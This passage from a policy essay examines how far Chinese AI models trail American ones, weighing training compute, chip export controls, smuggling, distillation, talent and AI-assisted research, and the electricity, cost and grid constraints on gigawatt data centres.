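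The second pair of scores comes from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?") by 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur. No Chinese model is now in the top ten of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth. It ranked fourth until late October, when Artificial Analysis revised the index to include real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. 祁 thinks the revision was reasonable, since people increasingly want AI for such work, and suspects that the older tests hid a real difference.

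Some independent evidence supports that suspicion. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly warns of a lag of up to nine months.

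The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured. Because developers release models in steps, a Chinese model's score will usually fall between those of two American models. Suppose that American models scored 300 in January and 340 in June, and a Chinese model scores 320 in September. The Chinese model is three months behind if measured from the June model and eight months behind if measured from the January one. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models, which would usually give a gap between those two figures. Raschka measures from the higher-scoring model, which tends to give a shorter gap, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. His estimate of three months is therefore probably near the low end, and most credible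 estimates fall between three and nine months.

### A much wider gap in compute

Chinese developers have trained their models with far less compute than that lag suggests. Epoch AI's data on models from 2023 to 2025 include estimates of training compute alongside the capability scores:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
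| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but the differences are so large that they would remain even if the figures were well off. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two and a half years earlier, and with less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Yet OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi's score only in April 2025, less than seven months before Kimi's release. If Moonshot had relied only on efficiency gains available to every developer, and those gains were threefold a year, training with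 a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute would have put it about two and a half years behind GPT-5. With tenfold gains a year, it would still have been 14 months behind. Moonshot must have made up much of the difference in some other way.

Chinese training runs also barely grew, as they should under a chip shortage. DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot's run 11 months later was only about a quarter larger, while training compute for frontier models in general was growing about fivefold a year. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still less than GPT-4 used.

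Chinese developers' smaller training runs could also be partly a choice. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s running for less than two months, and DeepSeek could have run those chips for longer even if it owned no others. A developer that can get a good result with little compute has little reason to use ten times as much. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse than its coverage of others, so it could have missed larger runs.

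But Chinese developers complain of a shortage. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could use much of its own for research on the next generation. A lack of computing power for research would hurt a developer more than a small final training run, because without spare chips it can't test which new methods work at scale. 祁 also says Chinese companies had clearly less compute than American ones, and credits their catch-up to better algorithms, architectures and efficiency.

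Estimates of national totals are older and rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China, but the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The bureau later approved licences for more than four times that many American chips in about six months, although few of the powerful H200s among them had reached China by July 2026. Kessler's estimate is a poor guide to Chinese output now, because the country's factories have had more than a year to expand since he gave it.

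### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation from American models, practice environments bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

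Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, a single developer running them together at 40% of their peak speed could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about three and a half months. In practice the chips are split among many buyers, so this calculation shows only that smuggling on that scale is substantial. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long doubted that smuggling was happening. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

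For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, instead of smuggling them into China. This makes national shares of compute hard to interpret, because the rented chips count towards Malaysia's total, not China's.

Distillation is another way around the shortage. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which copies some of what a rival's compute produced. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of having about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and supports strict chip controls.

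Even if the figure is accurate, 16 million exchanges is a small amount of text. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But fine-tuning takes only millions of well-chosen examples, so 16 million is about the right number for teaching a pre-trained model to reason, write code and use tools. Distillation therefore saves a developer many of the experiments needed to find good training examples, but much less of the compute for the main run. It also tends to keep the developer behind, because the model it copies has to exist first.

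tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves more attention than the other American contributions, because it may matter a great deal to Chinese models and American companies could do something about it. 祁 writes that they are already trying, and that Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own compute, data and original training methods. If that is right, chip controls will have more effect when access to American models is tight, and past lags will understate future ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American developers also build products on Chinese open models, so stopping the exchange would cost both sides something.

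### What would have happened without the controls?

A lag of three to nine months doesn't show what the controls achieved, because there is no good proxy for what the lag would have been if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips to China.

The United States imposed the chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but Epoch AI's record of the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, so we can't use it to compare the gap before and after the controls. The restrictions also changed so often that Chinese developers were never completely cut off. They could legally buy Nvidia's H800 for about a year, and later the H20.

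Another approach is to compare China with Europe, where developers could buy any chip Nvidia made. Mistral Medium 3, released by France's leading AI company in May 2025, still scored only 135 on Epoch AI's index, four points below what DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. Access to chips is therefore not enough to produce a frontier model. But Europe differs from China in too many other ways for the comparison to show how Chinese developers would have done with the same access.

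Supporters of the controls say the restrictions bought time. Chinese training runs stayed small while American ones grew, and people inside the Chinese industry say compute is a constraint. If Chinese developers could get within seven months of the frontier with a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, they would very likely have done better with four times as many chips. The American lead may also be growing more valuable. 祁 suspects that American companies have begun to pull away because they use their current models to help develop the next ones, and a company with more chips can run more of that research.

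Critics reply that the controls spurred China to find substitutes. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese firms that have learned to be more efficient, and regards it as an open question which approach will do better. The critics' argument is weaker when the substitute is a better method. Chinese developers publish many of their methods along with their models, so American companies can use the same methods on far more chips. And a method that halves the cost of training is worth having even for a company with plenty of chips, so some of this work would have happened without the controls.

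The argument is stronger when the substitute is a chip. A Chinese firm that would never have chosen Huawei's processors over Nvidia's now has to buy them, and Huawei gets the customers and the engineering experience that critics warned about in 2022. The United States doesn't share in this benefit. How much Huawei's gain matters depends on whether the restrictions on chipmaking equipment hold, and their effects will take longer to show than those of a missing shipment of GPUs.

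The controls probably held back Chinese frontier models by months rather than years. They account for all of the present lag if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level with American ones. But American companies started ahead and spent more, so Chinese developers would likely have trailed anyway, in which case the controls account for only part of the lag. The effect would be larger than the lag only if Chinese developers would have overtaken the Americans without the controls, which is possible but not supported by much evidence. The effect could also grow as smuggling, distillation and old stocks of chips help Chinese developers less.

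tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know the lag for a different reason. They would like American companies to slow down together, to allow more time for safety work, and they need to know whether China would catch up in the meantime. For that purpose the present gap is misleading. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have nothing better to copy, and the homegrown part of their progress would decide how fast the gap closed.

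### Does training compute measure danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that even if the controls delayed Chinese chatbots by half a year, the delay would be weak evidence about China's ability to do harm with AI. The mirage is the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to build it, and that restricting computing power is therefore enough to prevent misuse.

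Their main example of this assumption in law is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times the training compute of GPT-3. The order cited fears about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks, but the number of operations triggered the rules, not a test of whether a model could help with such weapons or attacks. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

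The threshold does badly even at sorting chatbots. On Epoch AI's figures, it would have covered Grok 3 and Grok 4 but missed every Chinese model in the table above, as well as GPT-5, which scored higher than either Grok model. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and got the same score. The threshold needs fixing if it misses the highest-scoring model of August 2025, even though a defender could fairly say it was only a quick first filter for picking out models that deserved a closer look.

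Gupta and Reddie are more worried about systems that are not chatbots. Ukraine's armed forces use small models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer for robots and drones that is roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. An H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure used in the export rules, so an Orin would score about 1,100, below the 1,600 at which the 2023 rules start. Any plausible tightening of the controls that covered such a device would also cover a vast number of ordinary products.

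Their other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin named after the Chinese word for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Its makers built it to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset shows that someone wants such a model and that training it would take little compute, but not that the model works on a moving ship in bad weather or that any weapon uses it. The evidence from Ukraine is stronger, because those models are already in use.

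Such systems matter because of what Gupta and Reddie call exchange ratios. If a drone that costs thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a vehicle worth millions, the other side cannot keep absorbing the losses. A small model that improves the drone's aim may then matter more in a war than a far larger model that drafts reports. The United States is especially exposed because its forces depend on a fairly small number of very expensive ships and aircraft.

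They also argue that because Washington never said precisely what harm the controls should prevent, officials could loosen them without showing that the harm had become less likely, and security policy turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. They cite the recent approval of H200 sales to China as an example. A clear definition would have made that decision harder to defend, but might not have prevented it. The administration argued that China should depend on American hardware, and officials who believed that could have accepted any definition of harm and still approved the sales.

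### Gupta and Reddie on Buchanan

Gupta and Reddie trace the mirage partly to Buchanan. In their account, his 2020 CSET report argued that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, and that people overrated data as a chokepoint. They say this argument prepared the way for a shift from treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a proxy for the risk of weapons.

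They are right that Buchanan thought people had exaggerated the strategic value of data. The rest of their description fits his Foreign Affairs essay better than his report, the only work of his they cite. In the report, Buchanan presents the triad as a way to understand what machine learning can do and what follows for policy, and he treats which input matters most as an academic question. "Durable" describes his view particularly poorly, since he warns in the report that controls on chips would probably do more harm than good in the long run.

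Their larger point doesn't depend on Buchanan, however. He wanted to slow a rival's progress in AI, and for that it is enough that AI needs compute and that compute can be withheld. Deciding which models are dangerous is a different task. Officials later used compute for both, but its success at one is no evidence that it suits the other.

### Testing what systems can do

Gupta and Reddie propose defining the harm and testing for it instead of using thresholds. Their definition of weaponisation covers any AI system that someone intentionally uses to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and any system that could immediately be used this way, whatever its developer intended. It also covers systems that greatly reduce the skill, time or money needed to cause such harm. A model that monitors crops would not count merely because someone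 could do a lot of work to retrain it to find military targets. The definition does not include the amount of compute. They take this approach from the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons more by their effects and use than by their physical form.

Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A chemical weapons test would require a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than describe a nerve agent. The proposal criticises an existing test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for measuring mostly knowledge, since a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to plan a synthesis. A cyber test would measure how quickly a model finds and exploits flaws in deliberately vulnerable software. A military test could require a model to recognise targets from degraded sensors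 or under electronic jamming.

The proposal covers all three inputs of the triad. A chipmaker that wanted an export licence for a new processor would have to lend some units to the evaluators, who would test whether it made dangerous tasks noticeably easier. Companies with large private datasets for training generative AI would supply a representative sample. Researchers would use these chips and data to build the best algorithms they could, and would repeat the tests as methods improved. If a cluster of mid-range GPUs proved enough to find software flaws automatically, for example, the Commerce Department would have to update its chip thresholds at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, would oversee the tests in a secure government facility.

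Officials would learn much more from this than from a count of operations. But a test can reveal a danger that no government can control. If the Jetson Orin is good enough to guide a drone, a lower chip threshold will not help, and armies will have to rely on jammers, decoys and better defences. The programme would also pay skilled people to build the most dangerous systems they can from the best available parts, so the facility's security would be very important. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge other risks, such as developers tailoring their models to the tests and privileged firms gaining from a testing bottleneck.

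They also say that they don't consider compute irrelevant, and evidence from cybersecurity supports this. The strongest general hacking abilities have so far appeared first in frontier models, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Nobody has got comparable results from a model with a few million parameters. Unlike recognising a tank, finding an unknown flaw in an unfamiliar network takes broad knowledge and long chains of reasoning, which developers have so far got mainly from large training runs. Compute is therefore a much better measure of threats that need general ability than of threats that need one narrow skill, and chip controls can delay the first kind but barely affect the second.

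### When dangerous abilities become cheap to copy

Dangers that start at the frontier also spread beyond it. Browser makers publish the code for a security fix some time before most users receive it, so an attacker who works out what the fix repairs can attack browsers that still lack it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using GLM 5.3 needs only enough compute to run a model that has already been trained, which a limit on training compute doesn't prevent.

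One response is to focus less on who can train a dangerous model and more on who can obtain one, which makes the model's parameters, or weights, the obvious thing to protect. If a rival gets stolen weights from a private frontier model, its shortage of training chips matters much less, because the training is already done. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Open models trail closed ones by a few months on most measures, so when a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model, software makers have about that long to prepare before open models have it too.

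Specialised information is the other thing to protect, though withholding it had a limited effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A compute threshold would have treated the two versions alike. But Kimi's predecessor had scored only 33%, so most of the improvement survived the removal, presumably because a model that is very good at programming can work out a lot about breaking software for itself.

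Withholding information should work better where a model cannot infer the missing part, such as the results of unpublished laboratory experiments or labelled pictures of a particular warship's radar. The information would also have to stay withheld after the model's release, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further on whatever the developer left out, and training on a small specialised collection takes very few chips.

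## Is talent a fourth input?

People design chips, clean data and invent training methods, but talent is not one of the triad's inputs. Writers on AI policy have fitted talent into the framework in three ways, and the choice affects which workers a government thinks it needs.

Buchanan treats talent as the basis for algorithms, and visas and education as the policy tools for increasing it. Others have followed him. A policy paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) calls talent key to "the algorithm leg of the AI triad" and immediately discusses the trouble foreign researchers have getting visas.

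*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that people are behind all three inputs and "orchestrate" them to produce a model. For algorithms, it gives the example of the transformer, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. For data, it points to labelling, in which people mark up examples or grade a model's answers. The labelling market was worth about $5 billion in 2023, and much of the work went to developing countries with lower wages. The *AI Talent Report* (2025) from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) takes an equally broad view of talent and also counts the people who develop hardware and operate data centres.

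*Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) lists talent alongside data, computing power and institutions. The list omits algorithms, so talent replaces them rather than being added to the triad. This makes some sense for a government, because anyone can use a method once it is public, while a researcher usually works for one employer at a time. Although researchers can resign, they are more like chips than algorithms in this respect.

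Compute depends on talent, as algorithms do. China's lack of expertise in building chipmaking equipment was one reason to expect that it would struggle to replace foreign chips. The October 2022 rules also restricted China's access to talent in order to limit its compute, by barring Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Buchanan's framework, however, counts skilled immigration only for the algorithms it leads to. An official who combined that view with the claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier might wrongly conclude that immigration hardly matters.

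ARI names four technical roles as the most important. Research scientists come up with ideas, and research engineers build the software to test them. Data-centre engineers keep huge numbers of chips working together, and product engineers turn models into something people can use. Defining talent as people who work on algorithms excludes the last two roles, and even ARI's list leaves out chip designers.

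ARI uses ChatGPT to show what product engineers contribute. Programmers could already use GPT-3 in 2020, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch in late 2022, and 100 million within two months. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model by then, so the interface explains only part of this growth. Governments also need a group that ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* describes as people who actually understand how these systems work, regardless of who wrote the algorithms.

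Treating talent as the source of all three inputs is the most accurate approach, but it gives little guidance by itself, because nearly every engineering course then counts as AI policy. It becomes useful once a government asks which workers are scarce at which stage. Listing talent as a fourth input makes it harder to overlook in a budget, but anyone who then estimates how much each input contributed to AI progress will count some of that progress twice, because better algorithms are largely the product of talent.

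### What researchers said they lacked

In 2023 CSET published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey that asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their work. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the survey drew on a list of about 31,000 people, mostly researchers who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus some technical staff in industry. In mid-2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two thirds of those who completed it worked at universities and 29% in industry.

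The survey asked what had mattered to each respondent's most significant recent project. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The wording favours talent, because almost every project needs skill to succeed, while many need only a modest amount of compute.

Asking respondents how they would spend more money avoids this problem. 52% said they would first hire researchers or programmers if their current project's budget doubled, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute.

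CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress. That was a reasonable reading of the survey, but the heaviest users of compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often changed their plans because they had too little. Writing in The Hill, Musser, the report's lead author, urged policymakers to serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". National AI strategies have since come to focus mainly on those models, whose developers resemble the survey's heavy users much more than its typical respondent.

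CSET also misjudged the growth in the largest models' computing needs. The announcement of a May 2023 event, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, says that this growth was slowing, but frontier training runs have kept growing fast. The survey is still good evidence of what most American AI researchers wanted just before ChatGPT, though it is a poor guide to what limits a frontier developer in 2026.

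Talent can also be important without being scarce. In an earlier CSET brief, Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky found a lack of evidence for an AI talent gap in the United States.

### Counting talent in China and the United States

In ARI's comparison, China was projected to produce 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. In 2023 China had seven million software engineers and the United States had four million. China has four times as many people, so the United States has about twice as many of each per head, but total numbers matter more in a contest between states.

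These totals are a weak measure of AI talent. A doctorate in marine biology counts the same as one in machine learning, and the figures show where people studied, not where they went to work. ARI also found too little data to compare data-centre engineers or product engineers, two of the four roles it considers most important.

ARI suggests that the concentration of elite researchers may matter most, since small groups developed AlphaGo, the transformer and the GPT models. Figures from the think tank MacroPolo show the United States ahead in attracting such researchers, but they stop at 2022. Chinese developers have since come within months of the American frontier with far less compute. They copied some of what they needed, but they probably couldn't have done this without many excellent researchers of their own.

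The American lead depends on people choosing to come and stay. ARI describes Chinese programmes that recruit hundreds of top researchers a year, with housing and signing bonuses of more than $400,000. American companies can outbid these programmes for the very best researchers, with alleged offers of up to $100 million, but not for everyone. A researcher who can't get a visa may also be unable to accept an American offer.

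### AI systems as research labour

These figures all count people, but a developer can now get some of its research labour by running AI models on its own chips. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

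METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. He also says that the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, which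 is some evidence that it was not looking for a dramatic result.

A small experiment supports the general picture. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with help from a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is one narrow task, and the comparison is between two AI assistants, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

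Speeding up researchers does not speed up research by the same factor. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job, which could lower the factor to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

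Research also needs compute for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of research = (research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, 2.83 times the labour gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times the pace. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, with a median estimate that AI had multiplied their own output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thinks this very unlikely. People also judge their own speed badly. In an earlier METR study, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster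 when it had made them about 20% slower.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Even if AI can do a researcher's work, research labour may not be able to replace chips. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as in Kwa's example of butter and margarine. Complements, like left and right shoes, are of little use without each other.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats researchers and compute largely as complements. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useful for research only when someone has an idea to test. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use separate compute. Tadepalli argues that accounting for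 experiment compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. Doubling both research labour and compute for experiments doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

The same formula suggests that a developer with a fifth of its rival's compute for experiments needs roughly 3.7 times the research labour to keep up. China's lead in doctorates is less than twofold, so even if it carried over in full to AI research, it would offset only about a twofold shortage of compute. The exponents are one researcher's estimate, and a shortage could hurt more than they imply, since some methods show their value only in large experiments.

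That country would fall much further behind if AI took over the research. Suppose two countries have equally good human researchers, but one has a fifth of the other's compute. By the formula, its research runs at about half the other's pace. If AI systems do all the research, labour also comes from chips, so the country with a fifth of the compute has a fifth of the labour too, and its research runs at a fifth of the pace. Chip controls would then restrict a rival's research labour as well as its compute for experiments.

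A developer short of chips could use AI to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that these methods would narrow the gap only if they helped that developer more than its rivals. AI research labour seems likely to widen the gap, because developers with more chips can run more of it.

### Which people a government would still need

If AI mostly replaces researchers, a government should worry less about the number of science graduates and more about chips and the people who make and run them. China's larger number of graduates, and American programmes to match it, would lose much of their value. A country with few scientists but plenty of computing power could use AI to do much of the research it lacked the people for.

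If AI does the routine work but people still choose what to try, each of those people directs far more work than before and becomes more valuable. ARI raises this possibility, suggesting that AI could reduce the need for junior engineers while making rarer talent worth more. A government would then do best to attract and keep a fairly small number of exceptional researchers, and refusing a visa to just one of them could be a serious loss.

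The evidence so far fits the second case better. In April 2026, as Kwa notes, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This may not last. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. Outsiders could follow this shift more easily if developers published the figures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes, including how much of their research AI does and how they divide their compute.

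These dates matter because talent policies work at different speeds. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish after 2030, whereas a researcher who gets a visa can start work within months. A government that takes Todd's extrapolation seriously should therefore prioritize recruitment over new doctoral places. But cutting doctoral training because of a trend at one company would be reckless, since rebuilding it would take many years if the trend stopped.

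METR's findings also come mostly from software tasks with clear answers, so they are weak evidence about engineers who run chip factories or electricians who wire data centres. If chips are becoming a source of research labour, a shortage of these workers would slow research as well as construction. The shortage of technicians may be the easiest to fix, since ARI thinks training programmes could prepare people for entry-level data-centre jobs within a year.

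## Where do money and electricity fit?

Money buys chips, licenses data and pays researchers, and electricity runs the chips. Both affect a model only through inputs that the triad already covers, so listing them separately would count those inputs twice, as adding talent would.

That defence of the triad holds up as an account of how AI works. But a government that wants more compute has to consider chips, power and money separately, because they come from different owners, arrive on different timetables and respond to different policies. A few foreign factories make the chips, local utilities supply the electricity, and shareholders and lenders provide most of the money. A shortage of any one leaves the others unused. Buchanan seems to accept this. He told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that China was "crushing" the United States on energy production, and called energy "another fulcrum of competition".

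### A one-gigawatt data centre

A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. According to Quartz (2026), the first five AI data centres of that size were due to start up during 2026. If such a site ran at full load all year, it would use

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh, or about 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Real sites use less, because the chips aren't always busy. Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment that runs at 71% of capacity on average. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the equipment's electricity use, so the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year.

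The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on their generation. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, estimates that a gigawatt site built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin system would hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is about 256,000 chips. For the previous generation, the GB200, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site. Nvidia rates those chips at up to 1,200 watts each, so a gigawatt would power about 330,000 of them.

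A gigawatt could also run nearly 700,000 of the older H100s, based on the power use in the 2024 compute study plus the same 14% for overheads. At 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. The newer chips would finish sooner, even though there are fewer of them, because each does much more work per watt.

Foxconn puts the cost of its site at up to $47 billion, including about $32 billion for the racks. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the most advanced AI data centres cost $40–50 billion per gigawatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant of the same power. Estimates from late 2025 were further apart. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) contrasts $35 billion from the broker Bernstein with $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate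 assumed more expensive future chips.

Electricity is a small part of the site's annual cost. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, 7.1 TWh costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total. Foxconn expects a bigger power bill, $1.3 billion, but estimates that the hardware loses six times that much value each year. A developer whose finished data centre waited a year for a grid connection would therefore lose nearly $8 billion as its equipment aged. Developers thus have good reason to pay far above the normal price for electricity that arrives sooner, so a low electricity price is weak evidence that a country has enough power for AI.

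### The slowest part of the project

The parts of a data centre take very different times to get:

| What the project needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A new chip factory | About 2 years |
| The data centre, from empty land to operation | Under 2 years for the largest sites |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | As long as 5–10 years in many places |

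The construction time comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and the rest from the IEA. The fastest builders take even less time, and xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months. Data-centre companies had signed up for 45 gigawatts of small modular nuclear reactors by the end of 2025, but the IEA doesn't expect the first of these projects to run until around 2030.

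Developers who buy from existing chip factories avoid a two-year wait but have to compete for the output. Analysts cited by the IEA think that global production of high-bandwidth memory can support about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. A one-gigawatt site would use about two weeks of that supply.

Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. A single generator can fail, and the power use of AI servers can swing by half within a second, so these sites need 30–70% more generating capacity than their demand. Gas turbines are scarce, and orders for them rose by 70% in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that it will be a quicker route for the industry as a whole.

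In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 114 gigawatts and roughly double the 485 TWh used in 2025. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that AI is the main cause of the increase. The IEA's earlier report on energy and AI lists the bottlenecks as slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Chips and electricity are therefore both limiting growth, and which matters more depends on the place.

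The strain on electricity supply is local. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet, citing the same outlook. Fewer than a hundred large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand.

Companies will not build everything they have planned. In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 gigawatts, more than twice the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts. These requests overstate future demand, but they still slow down serious projects because engineers have to study every request before approving it.

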